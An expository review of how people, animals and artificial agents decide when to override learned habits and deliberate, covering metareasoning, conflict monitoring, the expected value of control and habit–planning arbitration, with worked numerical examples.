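# Triggering deliberation when learned responses meet unfamiliar situations

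## Learned defaults, deliberation and the trigger between them

People and many artificial agents mostly act on learned responses, and reason about a particular case only when something prompts them to. Psychologists, neuroscientists, economists and computer scientists have studied that prompt under names such as metacognition, arbitration and metareasoning (reasoning about how much to reason). For example, a driver who has taken the same route to work several hundred times makes the turns while thinking about something else. One morning a barrier blocks the road at the second junction. She brakes, looks for a diversion sign, recalls the nearby streets and picks another route.

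Her habitual turns are a *default*, a fast response that she learned and produces without fresh reasoning. Working out the detour is *deliberation*, which is slower reasoning, planning or search on the case at hand. The *trigger* is whatever causes her to deliberate instead of simply following the default. The closed road is a small example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent met while learning and those it meets in use.

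A barrier easily triggers deliberation because the car cannot go on. If the town had instead made her street one-way overnight and put up a small sign, her default would be just as wrong, but nothing would stop her from following it, and she might well drive in against the traffic. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from changes like this, which make a default wrong without blocking it.

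Machines can have the same division of labour. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) also begin with drivers on familiar and unfamiliar roads. They built agents with a *reactive policy* (a trained mapping directly from observations to actions) and a planner that searches for a route using an accurate model of the world. The reactive policy learned by copying the planner on half of the tasks. It does nearly as well as possible on those tasks but can do far worse on the rest. A *meta-policy* chooses whether to act on the reactive policy's default or deliberate with the planner.

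Planning every time would avoid the problem, but thinking takes time and energy. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, treats knowing when to bypass the more demanding kind of thinking as part of rationality. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, points to "less-is-more" effects, where a simple decision rule reliably beats a more complex one. An agent that deliberated about everything would therefore be slow and would sometimes do worse.

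### From signal to new default

A trigger monitors a quantity, called the *signal*, and starts deliberation when the signal reaches a value called the *threshold*. The slower deliberative process then takes control, and many designs store its result in memory to use as a default next time.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes an architecture called SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI). A fast solver responds to each new problem with a proposed answer and a confidence level. A supervising module compares the proposal with a quality threshold, taking into account the fast solver's past performance. If the proposal falls short and enough time remains, the module can start a slow solver, which never starts by itself. In a version that navigates a grid, the fast solver picks the move with the best record on past trips, and that record includes moves the slow solver worked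 out.

A hand-over to planning has a duration as well as a starting time. When Labiosa and Hanna's meta-policy triggers planning, the agent carries out the whole plan before the meta-policy can choose again, even if the plan has started to go wrong.

Storing the results of deliberation makes it rarer over time. Labiosa and Hanna ran a version in which the reactive policy kept training on the planner's choices. Its uncertainty fell, and the meta-policy gradually stopped calling the planner. Similarly, after a fortnight of roadworks the driver takes the detour out of habit, and she may keep taking it for a day or two after the barrier has gone. Some systems don't store the result. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can "think" by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) reports that such thinking restored the models' ability to count letters,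 though the computation required grew with the number of letters. The thinking leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model has to recount on every trial.

### Four kinds of signal

The most direct signal is *uncertainty* in the default's answer. A driver may not know whether a side street is a dead end because she has never gone down it. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of relevant experience and would be reduced by more data. She may also not know whether the next light will be red when she reaches it. That is mostly chance, so a hundred more trips would barely improve her predictions.

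A trigger that guards against distribution shift wants the epistemic part alone, and separating it out is harder than it sounds. The reactive policy of Labiosa and Hanna is an ensemble of four neural networks, and its uncertainty score comes from comparing their outputs. For continuous movements the score is

$$u(s)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}_i[\mu_{i,j}],$$

where $\mu_{i,j}$ is the movement that network $i$ proposes along dimension $j$ in state $s$. The score is high when the networks disagree. Networks that learned from the same examples tend to agree near those examples and to drift apart elsewhere, so disagreement is a reasonable stand-in for lack of experience.

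For discrete moves, they instead average the networks' probabilities and take the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This doesn't distinguish disagreement between networks from a tie between equally good moves. If two networks are certain of "left" and two are certain of "right", the average is 50–50. It is also 50–50, with the same entropy, if all four networks give left and right equal probability because both ways round an obstacle are equally short. More training might settle the disagreement, but the tie needs no deliberation.

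Randomness can even be a reason to deliberate less. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little random noise to the agents' moves, the trained meta-policies chose the reactive policy about 70% of the time, up from about 45% without noise, mostly because they stopped choosing long plans. Part of this shift surely comes from the rule that a plan runs to its end uncorrected, which lets errors accumulate. The shift might be smaller with a planner that could stop and replan.

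*Novelty* measures how much the present situation differs from those in memory, regardless of how confident the default response is. It can therefore flag cases where the default is confident but wrong. It also registers differences that do not matter, such as a newly painted house on the route.

*Conflict* arises when two responses to the same situation are incompatible. Dewey (1910) argued in *How We Think* that thinking begins in "forked-road" situations, like that of a traveller who has to stop at a fork in an unfamiliar region, and that there is no need for it while activity runs smoothly. He went further in his later book *Human Nature and Conduct*, where he wrote of habit, "Only a hitch in its workings occasions emotion and provokes thought". He thought deliberation starts when an established habit and a newly roused impulse block each other, and the person tries out the rival courses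 in imagination. Conflict cannot signal a need for deliberation when the person has only one response. For example, a driver who never learned to look for one-way signs feels no conflict on the changed street.

An agent stuck at a barrier can use *failure*, or lack of progress, as the signal to deliberate. This signal is fairly reliable because it depends more on what happened than on what the agent expected, but it arrives only after the default has acted. Labiosa and Hanna give their meta-policy the distance to the goal and a short history of recent readings, which is apparently enough for it to switch to planning when the reactive policy gets stuck against an object. In one of their test environments, a box-pushing puzzle, switching after a failure can be too late because a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out.

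### Misses and false alarms

In each case, the default is either good enough or wrong, and the trigger either fires or does not. When the default is good enough and the trigger does not fire, the agent avoids unnecessary deliberation. When the default is wrong and the trigger fires, the agent deliberates and may correct the error. A *miss* occurs when the default is wrong but the trigger does not fire. A *false alarm* occurs when the trigger fires even though the default was good enough.

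Lowering the threshold makes the trigger fire on weaker signals. It then catches more cases where the default is wrong, which reduces misses, but also more cases where the default is fine, which increases false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. No setting avoids both errors unless the signal perfectly separates the cases where the default is fine from those where it is wrong. Thorstad, who borrows this analysis from signal detection theory, concludes that the only way to rule out misses altogether is to override the default every time. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that the trigger was set badly, since a well-set trigger also misses sometimes. Judging the setting would require knowing the rates of misses and false alarms.

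Moving the threshold helps little if the signal stays the same when the situation changes. If the new one-way street feels as easy to the driver as the old two-way street did, a threshold low enough to make her deliberate there would also make her deliberate at every other junction in town.

### What deliberation is worth

Theorists usually set the threshold by treating thinking as an expense like any other. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) takes its epigraph from a 1967 example by the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to follow expected utility theory to the letter, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

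Russell and Wefald built the cost of thinking into the theory in 1991 and called the result rational metareasoning. In the version that *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives, the *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing in the best way afterwards, minus the cost of the computing. The agent keeps computing while some computation has positive value and acts when none has. For a single choice between default and deliberation this comes down to

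$$\text{deliberate if}\quad W\,(p_{\text{delib}}-p_{\text{default}}) > C,$$

where $W$ is what success is worth, the two $p$'s are the chances of success, and $C$ is the cost of deliberating.

For example, an agent might face a task worth 10 and believe that its default succeeds 92% of the time. Deliberation succeeds 95% of the time but carries a penalty of 0.5. Acting on the default is worth 9.2 on average and deliberating is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, so the agent is right to act at once. With the other numbers unchanged, deliberation is better only when the agent believes the default succeeds less than 90% of the time.

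Suppose circumstances change so that the default succeeds 30% of the time, while deliberation works as well as before. Acting is now worth 3.0 and deliberating is still worth 9.0. But the agent still believes the default succeeds 92% of the time, so it acts as before, forgoing a net 6.0 on average each time. The mistake comes from the agent's outdated estimate, not from the rule.

The same figures put a price on the two errors. Where the default would have succeeded, deliberating turns 10 into an average of 9.0, so a false alarm costs 1.0: half of that is the thinking, and half is the one time in twenty that deliberation botches something habit would have got right. Where the default would have failed, staying silent yields nothing instead of 9.0. A miss is thus nine times as costly, and the trigger ought to fire whenever the default has more than one chance in ten of being wrong, which is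 the 90% line again. (This assumes that deliberation does equally well whether or not the default would have failed. Hard cases are often hard for both, and then the gap narrows.)

Applying the rule requires measuring the benefits and drawbacks of computation in the same unit. Labiosa and Hanna measure both in time, counting 1 unit for each action and, in their standard setting, an extra 0.5 for each step of a plan. A computation with no immediate value may also be worth doing because it makes later ones possible, a distinction that *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) traces through the literature. For example, unfolding a map gets the driver nowhere by itself, so she would never do it if she evaluated each step separately.

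The agent has to estimate how much deliberation will help before it deliberates. *DeepJEPA* (2026) shows one way to do this. The system is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop, and it can refine each prediction up to four times. A small trained component estimates how much another pass would help and allows the pass if the estimate exceeds a threshold. During training, the component learned from the measured drop in error after each pass. Measuring that error requires the true outcome, which is unavailable in use, so the component then relies only on what it learned in training.

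### What starts the deliberation

An agent that worked out the value of computation by careful reasoning would be deliberating about whether to deliberate. This creates a regress, because if every decision to deliberate needed its own deliberation, none could ever begin. Lipman asked economists why an agent that fails to find the best action, because finding it takes too much effort, should be expected to find the best procedure for choosing actions, or the best procedure for choosing procedures. His own solution extends the hierarchy of choices beyond every finite level until it stops growing, and he proves that at that point a model can consistently have the agent take whatever option looks best to it. Lipman makes plain that this is a result about how to build models, and people don't actually work through these levels. Thorstad objects that each level takes rapidly more effort to solve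 and looks less like any problem that a limited agent faces. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) observes that in daily life people stop at some finite point. Something must therefore start deliberation without deliberating, and it should require little computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none at all in many settings, though a modest amount can beat both.

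Learning or evolution usually sets the trigger for deliberation. A sudden loud noise stops almost anyone, without their having to learn the response. Labiosa and Hanna's meta-policy learned when to switch through reinforcement learning, that is, from trial, error and reward. People may do something similar. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which a person learns from experience which mode of reasoning suits which type of problem. Dewey wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct* that stopping a habit takes force, and that another habit supplies it. A driver brakes at a barrier because she once learned to, and a change that makes her default response unreliable may make that learned trigger unreliable too.

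## How people override habits: supervisory attention and conflict monitoring

Psychologists study how people override habits under the term *cognitive control*. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed an influential early model in which learned routines compete quickly and a slower system can bias the competition.

### Competing schemas and a supervisor

The basic unit of the model is the *schema*, a stored routine for a well-learned action. Setting off in a car activates a high-level driving schema, which in turn activates schemas for steering, braking and turning. Seeing a red light further activates the braking schema because the light matches the conditions stored with it. Schemas that clash, for instance because both need the left hand, inhibit each other, so a small lead in activation tends to grow. A schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold.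 In this model, a default is a schema that does so without help from deliberate attention. Norman and Shallice call the competition between schemas *contention scheduling*, and they think it handles most routine behaviour without such help.

The *supervisory attentional system* can raise or lower the activation of schemas, but it cannot directly select which one controls action. Suppose the second junction activates the driver's usual left-turn schema at 0.8 and the right-turn schema at 0.3. To turn right, she has to use deliberate attention to shift the difference by more than 0.5 in favor of the right turn, and maintain that shift until she starts the turn. If her attention lapses before then, the activations return to 0.8 and 0.3 and she turns left.

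A strong habit can intrude even while a person is paying attention. The standard demonstration is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as RED in green ink. Reading is so well practised that the word interferes, even though people are trying to attend only to the ink.

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to need the supervisor:

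- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting, when an action already under way has gone wrong
- carrying out new or poorly learned sequences of actions
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- resisting a strong habit or a temptation

In all of these cases, contention scheduling alone is likely to produce an error. But supervision is slow and mostly handles one thing at a time. It also overrides the fine guidance that a practised routine takes from its surroundings, so a skilled action becomes jerky when the person starts to direct each part of it.

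### Slips and frontal-lobe damage

Everyday slips fit the model well. Norman and Shallice cite the psychologist James Reason's example of a person who went to the garage to drive to work and ended up in gardening boots and jacket. William James described someone who went to change for dinner and got ready for bed instead. In these *capture errors*, a frequent routine takes over from a less frequent one that shares some of its steps. They are misses because both people knew what they had meant to do, but nothing alerted them when the two routines diverged.

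Another slip has a different cause, a failure to keep suppressing a habit. Either Norman or Shallice had decided against another bite of a rich cake, but ate it during a brief lapse of attention. He had already recognised that the habit was wrong for the occasion and had begun to suppress it.

Patients with frontal lobe damage likewise can know that a response is wrong and still fail to override it. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, patients sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then have to switch to another. Frontal patients tend to go on sorting by the old feature even when the examiner tells them they are wrong. In one study they were also the most impaired group on the Stroop task. These patients are also unusually distractible, which looks like the opposite problem. Norman and Shallice trace both problems to the loss of the supervisor. Without it, patients cannot hold back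 a schema that is much stronger than the rest, or keep to the chosen one when several are about equally strong.

Norman and Shallice fitted this explanation to slips and clinical findings that others had already reported. The evidence supports a division between routine and supervised action better than it supports any particular account of what triggers supervision.

### What recognises a new situation

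An experimenter can use the five situations to judge when a person needs supervisory attention, but the person's own mind must also detect that a task is new or dangerous. Norman and Shallice write that people plan "when it is clear that no existing schemas are sufficient", but they don't explain what mechanism makes this clear.

A system of schemas does not easily register novelty. On the street that became one-way overnight, the kerb, the houses and the junction still match the conditions for the usual turn, so the schema for that turn is selected as easily as before. The small new sign makes a difference only if it activates some other schema. The supervisor could inspect every scene for novelty, but then it would run constantly, and contention scheduling would save no effort.

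In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) raised this problem for theories of control in general. They argued that a theory that doesn't explain how the mind detects the need for control relies on a homunculus, a little person inside the head who knows when to step in. They proposed replacing the homunculus with a signal that takes little computation.

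### Conflict between responses

Their signal is *conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. They measured it with a formula that the physicist John Hopfield had introduced for neural networks, called energy. Counting each pair of responses once, it is

$$E=-\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of response $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between responses $i$ and $j$. The connection is negative when the two inhibit each other, so the minus sign in front makes conflict positive.

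With two responses and a connection of −1, conflict is just the product of the two activations:

| Activation of first response | Activation of second response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conflict is greatest when both responses are strong and evenly matched. Two responses of 0.2 each are evenly matched but weak, so their conflict is only 0.04. An entropy score based only on the responses' relative strength would be the same for both ties.

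The formula is also symmetrical. If the right response has an activation of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, conflict is 0.09, and swapping the two activations leaves it unchanged. Conflict can therefore indicate that two responses are competing, but not which one is right.

In the Stroop task, the word RED in green ink activates both "red" and "green". If each activation reaches 0.5, conflict, which is their product, is 0.25. Concentrating harder on the ink might raise "green" to 0.9 and lower "red" to 0.1, which cuts conflict to 0.09. Botvinick and colleagues therefore treat conflict as a sign of too little control. They tested the idea by adding a conflict-measuring unit to an existing simulation of the task, without changing its settings from earlier work. As they expected, conflict was higher when word and ink disagreed than when the two matched or when the word did not name a colour.

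### Adjusting control from one trial to the next

Control also has to respond to the signal. Botvinick and colleagues updated it after every trial with the rule

$$C_{t+1}=\lambda C_t+(1-\lambda)(\alpha E_t+\beta),$$

where $C_t$ is the strength of control on trial $t$, $E_t$ is the conflict on that trial, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the scale. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly control changes. High conflict tightens control and low conflict relaxes it, so no separate rule is needed for standing down.

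People adjust in much this way in the flanker task, where they identify the middle letter of a row such as SSHSS. Right after a trial in which the outer letters indicated the wrong response, the outer letters interfere less. People then answer faster if the outer letters indicate the wrong response again, but slower if they match the middle one, as if attention had narrowed to the centre. A longer-lasting version of the effect occurs in the Stroop task, where the word interferes less the more often it names a different colour from the ink.

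The simulations reproduced both patterns, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for the flanker task and 0.95 for the Stroop task. The influence of a difficult trial halves with each new trial at 0.5, and about every 13 or 14 trials at 0.95. The same rule covers both tasks, but Botvinick and colleagues had to choose how quickly this influence fades in each. They report that the general pattern did not depend much on the exact settings.

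The same rule accounts for people slowing down after mistakes. Errors in these tasks are often hasty responses. The correct response becomes active a moment later, while the wrong one is still active, and the overlap produces conflict. In the simulation, this conflict lowers the readiness to respond, so the next few answers are slower and more accurate.

In this model, conflict on one trial changes control on the next. Botvinick and colleagues knew of no evidence that people strengthen control fast enough to improve their response on the trial that caused the conflict. The instructions have already told the person to attend to the ink or to the middle letter, so conflict changes how strongly she does so. This doesn't explain how a driver chooses a detour, and a person who overrides a habit with a response she already knows need not deliberate.

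Planning may still draw on the same conflict signal. Botvinick and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning a series of moves, activated the same brain region as conflict does. They suggest that possible moves compete when the solution is not obvious.

### Evidence from the brain, and rival explanations

That region is the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It is more active when word and ink disagree in the Stroop task, and more active still when such trials are rare and people have relaxed. This second result counts against the view that the region itself exerts the control, since it was busiest when control was weakest. A flanker study found the same thing, with more activity on misleading trials that followed easy ones. (One sentence in the 2001 paper gives the reverse order, apparently by a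 slip, since the prediction before it and the later discussion both require this one.)

Practice reduces activity in the region. In one experiment, people saw nouns and had to give a suitable verb for each. Activity rose at first, but after several rounds with the same list the scanner no longer detected the rise. It returned when people were given a new list. A new noun suggests several verbs at once, but with practice it comes to suggest only the usual one, so the region behaves roughly as a novelty detector would, even though nothing in this explanation measures novelty.

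Some researchers thought that the region detects errors, because an electrical signal from that part of the brain appears within a fraction of a second of a mistake. Botvinick and colleagues reply that the region is also active on correct trials with high conflict, and that one imaging study found error-related and conflict-related activity in the same spot. An error detector would also need access to the right answer while the person was giving the wrong one. If that information comes from the late activation of the correct response, the error detector is already very close to a conflict detector.

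Others have argued that the region responds to difficulty or to time on task, since hard choices take longer. But mistakes also activate it, and they are usually fast. Grinband and colleagues revived the time-on-task explanation in 2011 with evidence that activity follows response time, and that conflict has no further effect once response times are equal. Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick answered that competition slows responses, so comparing trials of equal length also removes much of the conflict. Their reply is fair, but it also means that the two explanations are hard to separate with this kind of data.

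In 2005 Brown and Braver proposed that the region learns the *likelihood of error*, and reacts to cues that have often preceded mistakes even when no responses compete. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues later looked for this effect and did not find it. In 2011 Alexander and Brown suggested that the region predicts the outcomes of actions and responds to *prediction error*, the difference between what it predicted and what happened. This fits the finding, a problem for the conflict theory from the start, that the region seems to react when people are merely told they have made a mistake. Botvinick and colleagues had already conceded in 2001 that conflict is probably one of several signals the region monitors, along with pain and negative feedback about performance.

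### The expected value of control

If several signals can call for control, something has to combine them and weigh the result against the effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen offered a theory of this in 2013. For each possible control signal $c$ in situation $s$, they define the *expected value of control* as

$$\mathrm{EVC}(c,s)=\sum_i P(o_i\mid c,s)\,V(o_i)-\mathrm{Cost}(c).$$

Each outcome $o_i$ has a value $V(o_i)$ and a probability that depends on the control signal. The sum is the person's expected gain from that signal, and the last term is the penalty for effort. According to the theory, people choose the signal with the highest total. Conflict, errors and surprising feedback matter because they are evidence about how much control is worth.

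This extends the choice between default and deliberation to a choice of how much control to exert. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing. With no control, the person is right 60% of the time. Moderate control raises this to 90%, but the effort subtracts 1 from the total. Strong control raises it to 95% but subtracts 2. The average totals are 6, 8 and 7.5, so moderate control is best. If a correct answer is worth 30 instead, the totals are 18, 26 and 26.5, and strong control is best.

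The benefits can also come much later. According to *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023), rats gave up reward at first to learn a task faster. Quick random responses would have earned them more early on, but they earned more in total by working at the task. If expected value had included only the next reward, it would have been higher for the quick random responses.

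### Learning when control is worth the effort

Working out these sums takes time, and a person often has to suppress a habit before it has run its course. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that people learn the answer in advance. The brain predicts the value of control from features of the situation, such as the colour of the ink or the presence of conflict, and corrects the prediction with experience. For a single control signal of intensity $c$, the *learned value of control* is

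$$\mathrm{LVOC}(s,c)=w_0+\sum_k w_k f_k(s)+u\,c+\sum_k v_k f_k(s)\,c-\mathrm{cost}(c)-w_T T.$$

Here $f_k(s)$ is 1 if feature $k$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $T$ is the response time, and the remaining letters, except the cost of control, are weights that the person learns. The terms $v_k f_k(s)\,c$ matter most, because $v_k$ is how much the presence of feature $k$ adds to the value of each unit of control. The trigger has become a learned response to cues, and it can fire before any conflict arises.

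Lieder and colleagues applied the model to five published experiments. In one, people earned money for naming some ink colours but not others, and they became faster and more accurate on incongruent words in the paying colours. In another, certain features of the Stroop display usually came with a mismatch and others with a match, and people handled mismatches better when the features predicted them. A third used pictures of animals with animal names printed over them. What people learned about a species carried over to new pictures of it, so they had not just memorised individual pictures.

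The model explained the results better than two simpler ones, one in which people strengthen rewarded associations and one in which they repeat whatever worked last time. Its success is partly due to fitting, though, because Lieder and colleagues estimated several of its parameters from the same experiments. For the flanker task, they also started the model with the assumption that control is worth more when there is conflict, so the result doesn't show that people learn that connection from scratch.

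A learned value can transfer to situations where it is wrong. Suppose each unit of control has been worth 4 whenever a certain ink colour appeared, and also 4 whenever a certain word appeared, but the two have never appeared together. When they do, the model adds the weights and predicts a value of 8, which calls for more effort than either did alone. Control might be useless for that combination. In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of error, in which people carry over what they have learned and exert control that isn't worth the effort.

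Misses come about in the same way. If a feature has nearly always come with a match, people learn to exert less control when they see it, and they are slower and make more mistakes when a mismatch comes. Reward can make this worse. Lieder and colleagues modelled a flanker experiment in which reward after an easy trial made people quicker on the next trial if it was also easy. They explain this as reward reinforcing low control. Several hundred smooth trips to work would likewise teach a driver to exert little control on her route. On the morning she meets the one-way sign, nearly every feature she has learned to use still predicts that control is not worth the effort.

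*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a brain could learn such a policy. It describes a neural network, based on a model of the prefrontal cortex, that was trained to choose its own computations. In simple choice tasks, the network came close to the best possible strategy, and its activity resembled recordings from macaques. These tasks are much simpler than a driver's decision to rethink her route.

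### A habit without a rival

A strong habit that meets no competing response produces no conflict, even when the habit is wrong. With activations of 1 and 0, the formula gives 0 whether the active response is correct or disastrous, so no conflict threshold can distinguish the two cases.

Laboratory tasks mostly obscure this limit because their instructions supply a competing response. A person doing the Stroop task knows that she should name the ink color and knows how to do it, so reading the word always competes with another response. The driver on the changed street has no such instructions. Two intuitive answers to a reasoning problem can also conflict, but only in someone who has both intuitions.

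In one experiment that comes close to the silent case, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their mistakes no longer produced the usual electrical signal. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the competition between responses had already ended in favor of the wrong one, so nothing opposed it at the moment of the mistake.

An early self-driving vehicle had a similar weakness. Its neural network steered from camera images, and on an ordinary road its output formed a single bell-shaped peak around one direction. At a junction, the possible roads distorted this output, and the vehicle used the distortion as a signal to get outside guidance. This works at a fork, but if the road ahead had been closed and still looked ordinary, the network could have produced a clean peak pointing straight at the closure.

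Other signals can cover part of the gap. Comparing the uncertainty of habit and planning does not require two active responses, and a cue such as a roadworks sign can trigger control in advance if the person has learned it from earlier encounters. Without these signals, the driver depends on outside feedback, such as an oncoming car's horn, which comes only after she has made the turn.

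## Comparing the uncertainty of habit and planning

A habit with no competing response produces no conflict, but an animal could still track how accurate its habits have been and plan when planning seems more accurate. Neuroscientists usually describe this idea in terms of two ways of valuing an action. *Model-free* control looks up a value stored from past rewards. *Model-based* control computes a value by looking ahead, using what the animal has learned about where each action leads and how good the outcome is. Model-free control is the default, and model-based control is a form of deliberation.

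### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

One experiment with rats separates habit from planning. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. This step is called *devaluation*. Afterwards, the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

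Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the competing predictions to two older theories of learning. Edward Tolman thought that animals connect an action with its outcome, so the rat should press less once it no longer wants the pellets. Edward Thorndike thought that reward only strengthens a response to a situation, so the rat should keep pressing as before.

Each prediction holds for a different amount of training. Moderately trained rats press the lever much less after the food is devalued, but overtrained rats tend to keep pressing for food they no longer want.

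Brain damage can reverse either result. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deep region associated with habit, still respond to devaluation after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats ignore devaluation. This suggests that each system can take over when the other fails. But *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) cautions that ignoring devaluation does not show that a habit controls the behavior, because the rat may have failed to retrieve or use what it knows about the food.

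### Two estimates and two variances

If the brain has two controllers, something has to settle which of them acts. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the more certain one does. In their model, each controller keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action, where value means the chance that the action eventually leads to a reward the animal wants. The mean of the distribution, $\mu$, is the controller's estimate, and the variance, $\sigma^2$, is its uncertainty. The value that guides the choice is

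$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mu_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } \sigma^2_{\text{plan}}<\sigma^2_{\text{habit}},\\ \mu_{\text{habit}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The higher this value, the more likely the animal is to take the action. The variance measures only epistemic uncertainty, so it is zero when the controller has learned with certainty that a lever gives a reward exactly half the time.

With some made-up figures for the lever press, the rule works like this:

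| Stage | Habit: mean | Habit: variance | Planning: mean | Planning: variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate training | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.02 | Planning |
| Moderate training, then devaluation | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Planning |
| Long training | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.01 | Habit |
| Long training, then devaluation | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Habit |

Devaluation lowers the planner's estimate to 0.1 in both cases. After moderate training the planner is in control, so the rat mostly stops pressing. After long training the habit is in control, and its estimate is still 0.9.

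Planning is more certain early in training because it uses experience efficiently. As soon as the rat finds a pellet in the tray, a planner can revise the value of every action that leads there. The habit system learns the value of pressing the lever from the stored value of the next step, so the pellet takes several trials to affect the value of pressing. Habit becomes more certain later because looking ahead is error-prone. Daw and colleagues add some computational noise for each step of the search, and more training does not remove it. Recalling a stored value involves almost no computation and so adds almost no noise.

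The same reasoning covers two exceptions to the effect of overtraining. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. In the model, their experience is spread over more situations, which hurts the habit system more than the planning system. Going to the tray also stays sensitive, because it is one step from the food and planning it adds little noise. The evidence for this second exception is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues show, the effect was significant only when they pooled several groups of rats. They also aimed to reproduce the general pattern of results, not exact response rates, so the simulations are better evidence that the explanation can work than that it is correct.

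The rule does not depend on how far apart the two estimates are. In the last row of the table they differ by 0.8, eight times the planner's standard deviation of 0.1. If a mechanism compared the estimates themselves, a gap this large would be an obvious reason to stop and check. The comparison would take little extra computation in this model, because both controllers are always running. But an animal that plans only when necessary has no second estimate to compare until it has already decided to plan.

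### The price of a few seconds' thought

Rats seem to stop planning once they know a task well. At the junction of a T-shaped maze, they often pause and look from one arm to the other before choosing, but they do this much less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out that a model in which the animal always plans can't explain this change. In their model, the animal plans only if the result is likely to be worth the time.

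The benefit is the *value of perfect information* (VPI), the amount the animal can expect to gain by learning an action's exact value. Learning it helps only if it changes the choice. Suppose a rat's habit system values pressing the lever at 5 and the best alternative at exactly 4, but the true value of pressing is equally likely to be 8 or 2. If it is 8, the rat presses anyway and gains nothing. If it is 2, the rat switches to the alternative and gains 2. The VPI is therefore half of 2, or 1.

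The cost is the reward that the animal gives up while it thinks. The rule is to plan about action $a$ in situation $s$ if

$$\mathrm{VPI}(s,a)>\bar R\,\tau,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward per second and $\tau$ is the planning time in seconds. With a rate of 0.2 per second and 3 seconds of planning, the threshold is 0.6. The rat's VPI of 1 is above it, so the rat plans. After more training the habit system may have narrowed the value of pressing to either 5.5 or 4.5. Both are better than 4, so no answer would change the choice, the VPI is zero and the rat presses at once. A richer environment has a similar effect. At 0.4 per second the threshold is 1.2, and even the less experienced rat would act on habit.

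The VPI uses only information from the habit system, so it is quick to compute. Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 and after 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated rats were still planning and changed their behaviour at once, but after 240 they had long since stopped planning and kept pressing the lever. With no food arriving, the average reward fell, so the rats lost less reward by taking time to think. The stored values of the two available actions also drew closer together, which raised the VPI. When the VPI eventually exceeded the reward lost by thinking, the rats resumed planning and their behaviour recovered.

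The two models make different predictions for an animal that can choose between two levers with different foods, one much better than the other. Daw and colleagues' rule predicts that planning stays in control, because the number of actions and foods keeps the habit system uncertain. The VPI rule predicts that the animal will form a habit, because it can be uncertain of both values and still know which is higher. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested these predictions.

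### Tracking reliability in people

People also mix the two kinds of control. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to its own second screen, but occasionally to the other one. Suppose someone picks A, lands on the screen that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner repeats A because it was followed by a reward. A model-based learner picks B because it is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. People's choices showed both tendencies. Activity in the ventral striatum, which the researchers had expected to carry a purely model-free signal, also reflected both kinds of prediction, so the two systems may be less separate than they are in the models.

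Habit and planning can also contribute to the same decision. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* reports a three-step task in which people planned part of the way ahead and used stored values for the rest. They planned fewer steps when they had less time to decide. A plan made this way can rely on outdated habits, because a change beyond the last planned step affects the decision only through the stored values.

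In a 2014 study, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty looked for the mechanism that divides control between the habit and planning systems. According to Business Standard's *Cradle of arbitration in the brain identified* (2014), people practised a computer game, then played it in a brain scanner, trying to collect coins of a particular colour that they could exchange for money. If a different colour becomes exchangeable for money, stored values become outdated, much as they do after devaluation, but a planner can work out a route to the new coins.

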